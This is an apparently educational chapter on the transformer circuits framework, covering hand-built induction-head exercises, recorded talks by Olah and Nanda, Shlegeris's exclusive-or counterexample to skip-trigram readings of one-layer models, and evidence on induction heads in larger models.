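| W_K¹ | 0 | 0 | Id |
| W_V¹ | Id | 0 | 0 |
| (W_O¹)ᵀ | 0 | Id | 0 |
| W_Q² | 10 Id | 0 | 0 |
| W_K² | 0 | Id | 0 |

The first two matrices have only two rows each. Adding two rows of zeros makes them the same height as the others and changes nothing.

At "ley", head 1 gives 99.8% of its attention to the preceding "urs" and about 0.1% each to " D" and "ley" itself, so it writes (0.001, 0.998, 0.001, 0) to dimensions 4–7. At the second "urs", head 2's query is (0, 10, 0, 0). The dot product of this query with the key at "ley" is 9.98, and its dot product with any other key is at most about 0.01, so head 2 gives "ley" more than 99.9% of its attention.

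The problem's wording can mislead students here. It describes head 2 as using the copied subspace "to construct queries and keys", but only the keys should come from it. If the query did too, head 2 would attend to tokens with the same predecessor as the current one. The second "urs" follows " D", so head 2 would divide its attention between the two copies of "urs" instead of attending to "ley".

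Multiplying the matrices along the K-composition path, W_QK² W_OV¹, gives 10 times the identity on dimensions 0–3. A trained model can only approximate this ideal matching matrix, but it is exact here because four tokens fit into a four-dimensional head.

### The same head in a rotary model

This solution needs two changes to work in a rotary model. Wendler (2025) works through both by hand in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*.

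The first change is in the previous-token head. Without a position code, it needs the same query and key for every token, and W_Q and W_K can produce these only if all the token vectors share something. Wendler therefore assumes that one dimension of the stream always equals 1. W_K turns this constant into the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, …), and W_Q turns it into the same vector rotated back one step and multiplied by α. Once the model has applied its own rotations, the score is highest for the previous token. Our head 1 needs only one pair of coordinates. If W_K¹ produces (1, 0) and W_Q¹ produces 50 · (0.866, −0.5), a rotation of 30 degrees per token gives the same scores as before. Wendler tried values of α from 1 to 100 on sequences of 20 tokens, and reports that real previous-token heads usually look like the one with α = 100.

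Head 2 is harder to adapt, because the model also rotates the coordinates it uses to compare tokens. "ley" and the second "urs" are three positions apart. If a pair of coordinates turns by one radian per token, a perfect match between these two tokens is multiplied by cos 3, or −0.99, and becomes a strong mismatch. Wendler therefore matches tokens only on the pairs that turn most slowly. At a rate of 1/10,000 radian per token, a match across 1,000 tokens keeps cos 0.1, or 99.5%, of its score. He tested this on a sequence of 1,000 random vectors and found that matches on the slow coordinates were nearly independent of position. But using only these coordinates leaves the head even fewer dimensions in which to tell tokens apart.

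### What students find out by doing this, and what is missing

Writing the weights forces students to deal with details that a description of the algorithm leaves out. One such detail is the factor of 50 in Exercise 2. Without it, the second head still scores "ley" highest, but gives it only 21% of its attention.

The exercises also don't handle tokens that have no earlier copy. At " met", the first head in Exercise 2 finds no better match than " met" itself, so it gives " met" 98% of its attention. It therefore copies position 4, and the second head searches for position 5, which the mask hides. The nearest unmasked position is 4, so the second head attends to " met" and, with a copying OV circuit, predicts " met" again. The version in Exercise 3 makes a milder mistake, spreading its attention almost equally over the five tokens so far. Trained heads avoid both problems by attending to the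 start token when there is no match. A student could add this to Exercise 3 with a fifth dimension in head 2's queries and keys, in which every query has a 1 and only the start token's key is positive.

The exercises are also much simpler than a real model. Four principal components can't separate 50,000 tokens, and a dot product depends on the length of the vectors, so a token with content (1, 1) scores 2 with itself but 3 with a token whose content is (3, 0). Wendler raises the problem of limited dimensions for real heads, since Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and its heads have far fewer dimensions. He asks whether a single head can copy every token or whether several heads divide up the vocabulary, but doesn't answer the question.

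Students also do not run any code or look at real text, so they never test whether a trained model contains the head they have built. Coding exercises can at least measure the behaviour. In *Exercise Class 5*, for example, students run a model on a random sequence that repeats, and the average log probability of the correct token rises from −6.289 in the first half to −0.843 in the second.

The largest omission is training. Weights that work on paper prove that a transformer can represent the algorithm, but not that training will find it. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues wrote that relatively little was still known about how induction heads emerge. Nanda reports that models with learned position vectors in the stream, such as GPT-2, form induction heads less easily. He guesses that having two ways to build them, K-composition and pointer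 arithmetic, weakens the training signal for each.

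## Recorded talks and the three-hour walkthrough

Students who get stuck on the paper can also hear some of its authors explain it. Anthropic's researchers recorded informal talks while still working out the ideas, and Chris Olah lectured on the results at Stanford shortly before publication. Neel Nanda later recorded himself reading the whole paper and commenting on it.

### Anthropic's own videos

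Anthropic released a video playlist with the paper in December 2021. The researchers had started recording it earlier to share their thinking with colleagues at other institutions. On the playlist's introductory page, *Transformer Circuit Videos*, they ask viewers to treat the videos like talks on early results at a research group meeting. They warn that errors are very possible and that the paper has superseded the first couple of videos.

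Elhage and colleagues link each video from the section of the paper it covers. The section on zero-layer models has one video, on theory. The one-layer section has one on theory and one on results. The two-layer section also has one of each, plus a third on "term importance", or how much the direct path, the individual heads and the virtual heads each contribute. A student who has followed the algebra can go straight to the results videos.

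The playlist also goes further than the paper. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Transformer Circuits*, one of the researchers said that the paper covers more or less the first half of the series. In the second half, Catherine Olsson describes the "induction bump", a brief change in the loss curve when induction heads form during training. Anthropic's second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, covered this in March 2022. The writer of the LessWrong post had watched the full playlist and recommended it as a way into the research. Where a video differs from the paper on material they share, students should follow the paper.

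### The Stanford lecture

Stanford's schedule for CS25, a seminar on transformers, lists Chris Olah as the speaker for Monday 15 November, on "Interpretability with transformers". The year was 2021, since Olah told the students that the work was a month or two from publication, and the paper came out five weeks later. The recording went online in July 2022 under another title, and Class Central's catalogue entry, *Transformer Circuits, Induction Heads, In-Context Learning*, also names Olah as the speaker. The talk was his first in public on the subject, and he admitted that he was still a little confused about some of it.

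The paper starts with the architecture and reaches induction heads late, while Olah starts the Stanford lecture with a puzzle about training. A model usually predicts the 500th token of a text better than the 50th because it has more text to go on, so the difference between the two losses measures in-context learning. This difference is small early in training, then grows to about 0.4 within a few hundred steps and stops growing. A loss lower by 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as much probability. The jump occurs in two-layer attention-only models but not in one-layer ones, where the difference only reaches about 0.1 even though most of their heads are used for copying.

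This gives the algebra a purpose, because students are looking for something that a second layer makes possible. But they have to wait for the answer, because Olah poses the puzzle about four minutes into the lecture and returns to it only after 48.

The writer of the LessWrong post found it hard to believe that large and small models score about the same on this measure after the bump, since large models seem much better at using context. Part of the explanation may be that the measure is a difference between two losses. Suppose a small model has losses of 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and a large model has 2.5 and 2.1. The large model is better at both positions, but the difference is 0.4 for each model.

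### How Olah introduces the induction pattern

About 44 minutes in, Olah shows the attention of one second-layer head on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, before naming the head or explaining its mechanism. Students see that the head attends to the start token until the name "Dursley" recurs, and Olah points out that it then attends to the token after the earlier copy. He introduces the term "induction head" after showing another example, from "Potters".

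He also gives students a memorable comparison between an induction head and a nearest-neighbour algorithm that searches the current text. A nearest-neighbour algorithm finds the most similar past case and predicts the same outcome. Here the past case is the earlier copy of the current token, and the outcome is the token that followed it.

Olah explains the mechanism in only about half a minute, saying that an earlier head shifts the keys forward by one token and that the query is then matched against them. A student could leave the lecture able to recognise an induction head on an attention map but unable to say which weight matrix reads the shifted information. The worked "Dursley" example and the exercises supply that detail.

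Olah ends with two demonstrations on larger models. In the first, a text introduces someone in French and then in English. At the English "I", a head attends to "suis", the French word after "je", and at "am" it attends to the French word for "from". The head still attends to the word after the matching one, but it matches words by meaning across the two languages.

The second demonstration uses a rule Olah made up. Each line has a colour or a month, then an animal or a fruit, then the label "true" or "false", which depends on the combination of the two categories. After "April dog", a head attends to earlier lines with a month and an animal, which have the right label, and especially to those with the same month. Olah said such examples made it more plausible to him that induction heads explain in-context learning in general, but that other mechanisms could well be involved.

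### What the lecture adds to the paper, and where it is less careful

One of Olah's examples of the skip-trigram bug is easier to remember than "keep in bay". After " Lloyd" has appeared in the text, a head may learn to complete "L" with "loyd", as with "Ralph" earlier. The same head may also learn to complete "C" with "atherine", because the names Lloyd and Catherine occur together. It then raises the probability of "Cloyd" and "Latherine" too. The mistake is obvious because neither is a normal name.

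The lecture also puts a number on the virtual heads. Elhage and colleagues call their effect on the loss "pretty small", and Olah gives it as 0.3 in total. That is not negligible, since it makes the correct token typically about 1.35 times as probable. His reason for setting the virtual heads aside is that 0.3 is shared among so many of them. With 144 virtual heads, each accounts for about 0.002 on average, so studying any one of them would explain very little. (The lecture's machine-made transcript has 124 virtual heads instead of 144, so its figures need some caution. It also turns "attention-only" into "attentionally" and gradient descent into "breaking descent".)

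The paper's treatment of eigenvalues is more careful than the lecture's. Olah told the students, "If you only have positive eigenvalues, everything you do is copying," but the two-by-two matrix discussed earlier is a counterexample. He also said that imaginary eigenvalues in an OV circuit mean that a token raises the probability of unrelated tokens.

The students' questions are useful too. One student asked whether "learning" was the right word, since a model that sees two worked sums and then completes "5 + 3 =" may have known arithmetic all along. Olah agreed that this was partly a question of semantics. He said the model may only have learned that the text is about arithmetic, but that it can also pick up functions it has never seen.

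### Nanda reads the paper aloud

Nanda recorded his walkthrough in late 2022, after leaving Anthropic. In *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the post that announced it, he calls the paper the coolest he has worked on, but also "very long and dense and at times confusing". So he spent three hours reading through it on camera and saying whatever came to mind. He did it in one take without preparation, and described it as something he could do in the evening when he was low on energy.

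He promised to tell viewers which parts are underrated, which are "a bit of a waste of time" and which he thinks do or don't replicate. The announcement doesn't list these parts, but he says there that the judgements are his own and that his co-authors might disagree. According to a viewer's comment, one piece of his advice was that the tensor products are not among the most important mathematics to understand.

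That advice holds up. The tensor formula for a head is only shorthand for a weighted sum, and ordinary sums are also enough to derive a virtual head. If head h₁ writes to the stream and head h₂ reads the result, then

Σ_j A^h₂_ij W_OV^h₂ (Σ_k A^h₁_jk W_OV^h₁ x_k) = Σ_k (A^h₂ A^h₁)_ik W_OV^h₂ W_OV^h₁ x_k

Students need to know this result, but they can do without the symbol ⊗.

In an interview a few months later, Nanda said his team had found induction heads in every transformer they had looked at, up to about 13 billion parameters. Olah wrote in February 2023 that a number of researchers had reproduced the general results about induction heads.

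Nanda later recorded more walkthroughs. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he and Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning read Anthropic's second paper. They aimed the video at people who hadn't read that paper, though Nanda expected viewers to get more from it if they knew "A Mathematical Framework". It covers only some of the paper, and Nanda planned a more technical second part. He thought such videos gave far more value for the effort than writing papers, and encouraged other researchers to make them.

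### The AXRP interview

The interview appeared on 4 February 2023 on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI. Nanda and the host, Daniel Filan, discuss "A Mathematical Framework", its follow-up and Nanda's work on grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training data. Nanda has to explain everything without diagrams, and Filan interrupts when something is unclear.

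Nanda illustrates why moving information can be the hard part of a task with a model that predicts the number at the start of a line. If the previous line began with 5, the answer is 6, and adding one is much easier than finding the 5. His example of heads that attend to the first token only by default is "The cat sat on the mat", where "The" may seem very important to many heads.

Filan asks whether the logit lens would also work on image classifiers. Nanda answers that many of them shrink the image as it passes through the layers, so a vector from the middle of the network has the wrong shape for the final matrix. A transformer's residual stream has the same shape throughout. Readers can easily overlook this in the paper, where it is assumed in every equation.

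Nanda also says that researchers understand attention heads much better than neurons. Someone who has just learned to read heads from their weights should know that this method covers only part of a normal transformer.

### Where learners get stuck

Two viewers described their difficulties in comments on the LessWrong version of *A Walkthrough of A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. One, a master's student in AI with a background in mathematics, had tried to read the paper before "with little success". After reading it for a discussion group and watching the video, the student felt able to understand its overall results pretty well. The student found it most useful to be told which mathematics mattered and which, like the tensor products, did not.

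The other viewer called the video fantastic but still didn't fully understand the paper, and planned to rewatch at least some of the video. The viewer had struggled most with induction heads and wanted more examples and a clearer way of showing the mathematics. Nanda later bought a graphics tablet and suggested a tutorial on induction heads.

These comments are self-selected. People who gave up after twenty minutes had little reason to comment, and neither did people who understood the paper without help. But other readers have had similar reactions. A blog review also called *Transformer Circuits* describes "a dense paper" from which the reviewer took a few high-level ideas. *Circuits are all you need* calls the paper a must-read but says the mathematics makes it look scary. People were still writing their own explanations in 2026, and *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) explains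 just one early step, that each head adds its own term to the stream.

The master's student had enough mathematics for the paper and still failed with it, so the level of the mathematics can't have been the whole problem. The paper gives readers little help in deciding what to skip. When tensor products first appear, Elhage and colleagues refer anyone who doesn't know the notation to an introduction in the appendix, which suggests that they should learn it before going on. With Nanda's advice, they can skip that step. Skipping wouldn't help the viewer who got stuck on induction heads, because they are the paper's main result. Working through a short text with actual numbers, as in the exercises, will probably help more there than another hour of commentary.

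## 2023: why one-layer models are more than skip-trigram tables

Many students come away from the paper thinking that a one-layer attention-only model is a bigram table plus a table of skip-trigrams for each head, and that anyone can read these tables from the weights. Elhage and colleagues encourage this reading. They open their one-layer section by claiming that such a model can be understood as this kind of ensemble, and they promise to show the correspondence rigorously. A reading club goes further on its page about the paper, calling the model "just" an ensemble of these tables.

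The paper qualifies the claim only in a footnote. A head's attention to a source token technically depends on every token so far, because softmax divides by a sum over all of them. On 18 February 2023, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research posted a counterexample showing how much this dependence matters.

### Four strings that defeat a skip-trigram table

Suppose a language has only four strings, all equally common: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model must predict the fourth letter from the first three. The fourth letter is T if the first letter is A or the second is D, but not both, and F otherwise. This function is called exclusive-or.

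No single earlier letter helps predict the last one. After an A, the last letter is T half the time, and the same is true after B, C or D. The present token is always Q, so bigrams don't help either. One can show with a little algebra that a sum of several skip-trigrams also fails.

Let s be the logit of T minus the logit of F. In a skip-trigram model, each earlier letter adds a fixed amount to s whatever the other letters are. If these amounts are a, b, c and d, and q is the contribution of Q itself, the model needs:

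| Text so far | Value of s | Required sign |
|---|---|---|
| ACQ | q + a + c | Positive |
| ADQ | q + a + d | Negative |
| BCQ | q + b + c | Negative |
| BDQ | q + b + d | Positive |

The first and last rows add up to 2q + a + b + c + d, and so do the two middle rows. This is impossible, because one sum would have to be positive and the other negative. Logistic regression, a standard method that predicts by adding up weighted features, fails on exclusive-or for the same reason. Adding each letter's position to the table wouldn't help, because each letter appears in only one position. A skip-trigram model could get three strings right, but only by giving the wrong answer a high probability on the fourth. It has the lowest loss when it gives T and F equal probability every time.

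### How two heads predict the last letter

A one-layer model with two heads can solve the problem. Shlegeris gave some tokens attention scores of 100,000, so that each head attends to practically one token. Smaller scores make the softmax easier to follow. Suppose the first head has these entries:

| Token | Score from Q | Effect of full attention |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | None |
| B | 4 | None |
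| C | 0 | Raises T by 5 |
| D | 0 | Raises F by 5 |
| Q | −4 | None |

On ACQ the exponentials of the scores are 0.018, 1 and 0.018, so C receives 1/1.037, or 0.965, of the attention. On BCQ they are 54.6, 1 and 0.018, and C receives only 0.018. For all four texts, the first head does the following:

| Text so far | Attention to first letter | Attention to second letter | Attention to Q | Added by the head |
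|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACQ | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 4.82 to T |
| ADQ | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.018 | 4.82 to F |
| BCQ | 0.982 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | 0.09 to T |
| BDQ | 0.982 | 0.018 | under 0.001 | 0.09 to F |

C has the same attention score in ACQ and BCQ, but in BCQ, B takes nearly all the attention C would otherwise get. B adds nothing to the logits, so it only switches the head off. The second head does the reverse: A switches it off, C raises F and D raises T. On ACQ, the first head adds 4.82 to T and the second adds 0.09 to F, which makes T about 114 times as probable as F. The correct letter is more probable by the same factor on the other three strings.

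A student who looked for skip-trigrams in these weights would get the wrong answer. The first head's tables contain "C … Q T" and "D … Q F", and the second head's contain "C … Q F" and "D … Q T" with the same scores, so they cancel when added together. A and B wouldn't appear in the list, because their OV entries are zero and the ranking formula in Schoeninger's notes therefore gives both a score of zero.

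The formula for a head's output shows where the missing information is. Write QK(b, a) for the score that destination b gives source a, and OV(c, a) for the effect of a on the logit of c. If the text so far is a₁, a₂ and so on, the head adds

Σ_j OV(c, a_j) · e^QK(b, a_j) / Σ_k e^QK(b, a_k)

to the logit of c. Each term's OV entry and the top of its fraction involve three tokens, as a skip-trigram should. The bottom of the fraction involves every token so far. Running the model twice hides this, because a frozen attention pattern already contains the outcome of the competition.

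The original claim fails even for a single head. With the first head alone, s is 4.82, −4.82, 0.09 and −0.09 on the four texts, in table order. The first and last values add up to 4.73 and the middle two to −4.73, but in any skip-trigram model the two sums would be equal. The second head is needed only to complete the exclusive-or.

A table that listed pairs of earlier tokens would solve this particular problem. But Shlegeris argued that for any fixed pattern length, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that a table of patterns of that length can't.

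*Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* (2024) proves that a single-layer transformer with n − 1 heads can represent any n-gram model, which predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it. Three heads would therefore be enough for the four strings. However, each head in the proof attends only to one fixed position and copies the token there. A later step combines the copies into a code with a separate entry for every possible history. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues have no such step, so any combining has to happen in the softmax.

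### Does training produce this kind of competition?

Shlegeris expected ordinary training to find his solution easily but reported no experiment. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* provides some evidence from a trained one-layer model with two heads. Each text contains two numbers from 1 to 4, possibly the same number twice, among irrelevant tokens. The text ends with a 0, where the model has to output which of the ten possible pairs the text contains.

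Each head learned a strict order of preference and attends to the first number in that order that the text contains. The order is 2, 3, 4, 1 for the first head and 1, 4, 3, 2 for the second. If the text contains a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to 3. This implies that there is no 2, so the head boosts only the pairs of 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, and boosts only the pairs of 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The correct pair, 3 with 4, is the only one that both heads boost.

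The task doesn't require this method. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model* points out that a single head with at least four dimensions can also solve it. For example, the head could attend equally to both numbers, and each number could add 3 points to its own double and 2 to every other pair that contains it. A text with 3 and 4 then gives 4 points to the correct pair and at most 3 to any other. Yet the two-head models overwhelmingly learned the orders of preference. Training can therefore produce competition even where addition would work, though a task with ten answers is weak evidence of how often this happens in models of ordinary text.

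### What else one layer can do

Nanda agreed that one-layer models don't literally consist of skip-trigrams, but he wasn't sure how much this would matter in practice. He listed several other things he presumed these models do.

A head can take distance into account by giving tokens lower scores the further back they are. This would suit "keep … in mind", where the words are usually close together. If there is no "keep" nearby, the attention can go to the start token instead. One skip-trigram can also block another within a head, as B blocks C in the example above.

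A skip-trigram also doesn't specify what happens when its first token, the source token, occurs several times. The effect depends on the competing attention scores. If the source token scores 10, the start token scores 0 and other tokens are negligible, one copy already receives over 99.99% of the attention, so more copies change almost nothing. If the source token instead scores 0 and the start token 5, one copy receives 0.7%, two receive 1.3% in total and ten receive 6.3%, so attention to the source token grows almost in proportion to the number of copies.

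Nanda also suggested that a head could detect the type of text. Words such as " yield" and " return" are much more common in Python code than in most other text, so a head could attend to them from any position and raise the logits of tokens common in code. Finally, a previous-token head can affect the prediction almost regardless of the present token. If the tokenizer splits "can't" and "don't" before the apostrophe, the present token is "'t" in both cases, and the head supplies the token before it.

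Much of this can still look like skip-trigrams in the tables, so it matters in practice how good the approximation is. Participants in REMIX, a Redwood research programme, tried to find out for a language model. Shlegeris summarised their results by saying that bigrams and skip-trigrams describe the model "somewhat but not excellently", but he gave no figures, so this is only an informal impression. He also knew of no persuasive evidence on whether the approximation is useful for interpretability.

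Nguyen's later *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* tests a related approximation more systematically. It builds rules from short word sequences in the training data and measures how well they match a transformer's predictions. But a rule can predict the same token as a model without describing how the model computed it, so a match can't show whether the heads use skip-trigrams.

### Can anyone read the weights without the data?

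Shlegeris used his example to dispute a broader claim by Elhage and colleagues, that every parameter of the one-layer model was now "contextualized and understandable". To him, that would mean knowing what a parameter does without studying the other parameters or the data. The score of 0 for C fails this test because its effect depends on whether the text contains A or B.

The right description of a head depends on the data as well as the weights. Suppose every string in the language began with A. The first head would then always raise T after C and F after D, and two skip-trigrams would describe it perfectly. The score for B would still be in the weights, but it would never have any effect. Someone with only the weights couldn't tell which of the two descriptions applied.

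Shlegeris also gave an example closer to real text, in which a head attends to nouns in a news article and raises the probability of related nouns. This would be unhelpful in a Python file, so the head might attend strongly to Python keywords and output nothing. A list of its strongest skip-trigrams would include the nouns but wouldn't show that Python keywords suppress their effect. He didn't claim that real models do this, only that nobody should rule it out without checking. He concluded that interpretability research should accept its dependence on the data instead of trying to avoid it.

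*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* also criticises reading parts of a model in isolation, but for a different reason. It studies transformers that process nested brackets and finds that one layer's attention pattern can be nearly random while the network as a whole still works. A reader can learn very little from one layer's attention map in such a network, even with all the data available.

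Olah welcomed the counterexample. He had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but not that the competition could produce this behaviour. He compared skip-trigrams to proteins that bind to one another. A protein that binds more strongly can block a weaker one, but it still makes sense to list how strongly each binds. He argued that skip-trigrams likewise remain a reasonable way to think about a one-layer model, as long as the reader remembers that they can block one another.

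Olah also thought that readers had taken the paper to claim more than he intended. In the phrase "independent skip-trigram models", "independent" described the heads, each of which is a separate model, and not the skip-trigrams within a head. He said he planned to add a clarification and a link to the example, but the one-layer section still opens with the original claim.

The counterexample settles the mathematical question, and Olah didn't dispute it. The larger disagreement is about what kind of explanation researchers should want. Olah distinguished a full table of binding strengths from a list of the proteins that block one another in practice. The list is shorter and highlights what usually matters, but only the table lets researchers predict what happens with an unusual combination. He cared most about whether models would be safe in situations unlike their training data, where an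 explanation tied to that data may fail.

One of his biggest worries was about explanations that hold only for a narrow set of texts. In Anthropic's early days, he had studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions. He quickly found clear patterns, but they did not hold across the full range of training text, because the components he had identified were often mainly doing other things. He described the investigation as casual, but it is a useful warning for students who test a head on a single sentence template.

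Olah accepted that the data has some use. The weights encode both "keep in mind" and "keep in bay" as valid skip-trigrams, so only someone who knows English could say that the first is correct and the second is a bug. He suggested starting with the full account of the mechanism and then using a particular set of texts to work out which parts matter for those texts. This would answer much of Shlegeris's objection, although it may be hard to do for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

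### The 2025 experiment with names

Adhikari presents his experiment on repeated names as building on Shlegeris's result. After "John Mary Mary" the model should output "John", and after "John Mary John" it should output "Mary". The six names give 60 possible texts, and every training batch contained all of them. The one-layer, two-head model's perfect score therefore shows that it can represent the task, but not that it generalises to new texts.

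Skip-trigrams can solve this task if they can include the position of the source token, as they could in the exclusive-or proof, although Adhikari writes that the task is beyond bigram and skip-gram models. Each name gets 1 point for coming first, 1 point for coming second and −1 for coming third. The correct name then gets 1 point, the repeated name gets 1 − 1 = 0, and absent names get 0. Multiplying all the points by 10 makes the model almost certain of the right answer. The trained heads seem to do something similar, since one copies the first two names and the other attends mainly to the third position.

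Adhikari also says that the second head finds whichever of the first two names is not repeated. In a single text, a one-layer head can't do this. Its score for "John" in first position doesn't depend on the third name, and neither does its score for "Mary" in second position, so the ratio between the two attention weights never changes. An average over several texts can still give the opposite impression. Suppose "John" always scores 2 and "Mary" always scores 0:

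| Text | Attention to first name | Attention to second name | Attention to third name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John Mary Mary" | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| "John Mary John" | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 |

The ratio of the first two weights is 7.4 in both rows. But counting only the first two names, the correct name receives an average weight of (0.787 + 0.063)/2 = 0.425, and the repeated name receives (0.107 + 0.468)/2 = 0.287. The repeated name receives less because its second copy takes weight from its first.

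Adhikari's version without position information is a better test of competition. A skip-trigram table without positions can't solve the task, because any bonus for appearing in the text favours the repeated name, and any penalty favours names that don't appear. The experiment is a good small example of two heads dividing up the work, but the trained model reached only about 70% accuracy, so it doesn't show a model perfectly solving a task that skip-trigrams can't. Adhikari also didn't test longer or more varied texts.

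### A more accurate version of the claim

Most of the original claim still holds. A one-layer attention-only model consists of a bigram table and, for each head, a QK table of scores and an OV table of effects on the logits. Together with the terms for position, these tables determine the model's predictions on any text, and a student can compute them all from the weights. But large QK and OV entries show only that a head will use a skip-trigram if the source token receives enough attention. That depends on the other tokens in the text, so the student has to run the model on varied examples and look at the attention pattern before concluding that a skip-trigram explains a prediction.

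## 2022 to 2026: what induction heads do in larger models

Elhage and colleagues worked out how induction heads operate in one small model without MLP layers. In March 2022 Anthropic published the follow-up they had promised, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues. It argues that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers.

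Students often confuse this hypothesis with two weaker claims. The first is that some trained models contain the copying mechanism, which consists of a previous-token head and a second head that matches and copies. The second is that large models contain heads that behave this way. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could have many such heads and still do most of its in-context learning by other means.

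### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models. The small ones had one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, and the others ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion. The researchers couldn't yet identify induction heads from the weights of models with MLP layers, so they defined them by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it shows the expected attention pattern, which they call prefix matching, and raises the logit of the token it attends to.

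"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) used the measure of in-context learning from Olah's Stanford lecture, the difference between the loss at the 50th token and the loss at the 500th. In models with more than one layer, the jump in in-context learning he described came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, which is only 1–2% of training for large models. Induction heads formed in the same window.

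The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* shows how the predictions changed. After the window, the model was much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. But it was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs", so an induction head would wrongly predict "Dursley" again.

The timing doesn't prove that the heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that at this stage models may learn to compose layers in general, which would allow other mechanisms to appear too. They also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model, compared with 200 for each small one, so two changes could seem simultaneous when they weren't.

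They therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to build. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at position j with the key before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Training sets the number α for each head, and the function σ turns it into a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is 0 in "Dursley met Dursley", the key at "ley" is the key of "urs". A single head can then search for "urs" and find "ley" without an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with this change should show it too. They did, and two-layer models improved earlier than before. This result is stronger evidence than the timing alone, but the researchers report it only for models with one and two layers.

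### Removing the heads

The strongest evidence comes from more than 50,000 ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues removed one head at a time from a trained model. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads.

Removing most other heads raised the score, which is the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. Suppose these losses are 3.0 and 2.6. Without a skip-trigram head, they might rise to 3.4 and 2.9, with a smaller increase at the later token because repetition in the text makes up for part of the damage. The score would then rise from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the model is worse at both positions.

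Anthropic did not run these ablations on the larger models. A bigger model has more heads to remove and each run takes more computation, so the total computation grows with the number of parameters to the power 1.33. A model with 1,000 times as many parameters needs about 10,000 times as much computation. Ablations are also harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, since attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning together.

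The paper grades its own evidence. The table gives the best evidence for each claim:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

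The claim in the bottom right-hand cell made the paper famous, and its "medium" rating may be too high. The measure misses much of what separates large models from small ones, because most of the large models' advantage appears within the first ten tokens and the measure starts at the 50th. Some of that early advantage may come from greater knowledge of the world, which lets a model learn more from a few words.

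### The error in the composition diagram

The small-model evidence also needed a correction. Olah added it to the end of Elhage and colleagues' paper, next to a summary of later research dated February 2023. It concerns the diagram of which heads compose in the two-layer model. For K-composition, the researchers had meant to compute the Frobenius norm of

(W_Q^h₂)ᵀ W_K^h₂ W_O^h₁ W_V^h₁

With the typical dimensions, this product is a 768-by-768 matrix. To save time, their software library moved factors from one end of the product to the other. Moving W_V to the front, for example, gives

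W_V^h₁ (W_Q^h₂)ᵀ W_K^h₂ W_O^h₁

which is only 64 by 64. The eigenvalue test for copying relies on the same shortcut, which also preserves the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). But it can change the norm. Take

A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

B keeps a vector's first entry and sets the second to 0, while A moves the second entry into first place. AB applies B first, so the entry A moves is already 0, and AB is the zero matrix. BA applies A first, and B then keeps the moved entry, so BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Both products have trace 0 and all eigenvalues 0, but AB has norm 0 and BA has norm 1.

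A correct shortcut is to compute the trace of (AᵀA)(BBᵀ), which equals the squared norm of AB. If A is the product of the first three factors of the composition product and B is W_V^h₁, then AᵀA and BBᵀ are both 64 by 64. In the small example they are [[0, 0], [0, 1]] and [[1, 0], [0, 0]], and their product is zero, which is the correct result.

The wrong formula happened to be useful because it responded strongly to induction heads and filtered out most other composition. Its factor W_V^h₁ (W_Q^h₂)ᵀ is large if the later head's query reads the same directions that the earlier head copies. An induction head needs this overlap because it compares the present token with copied tokens.

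In the corrected diagram, the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olah wrote that this fits the original discussion, which said that induction heads in other models can be more complicated than the minimal pair. He is right, since the paper describes a term for matching tokens further back. But the paper presented its own two-layer model as a simple case, and the main text still says that only one first-layer head takes part in significant composition, so a student who skips the correction will misunderstand this model.

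The mistake doesn't undermine the mechanism. The test on repeated random tokens doesn't use the norm, and neither does the eigenvalue test.

### Testing the circuit and watching it form

In his summary of later research, Olah credits Chan and colleagues with using causal scrubbing to give a more rigorous account of induction heads. In this method, researchers state exactly which information each part of a model uses, then replace everything else with values from other texts. For the "Dursley" example, the simplest explanation is that the key at "ley" matters only because it contains "urs". If so, the model should predict just as well with a key from any other text where "urs" is the preceding token. If the loss rises, the explanation has left something out. The loss would rise for an induction head that also uses the last several tokens, because the replacement changes the earlier ones.

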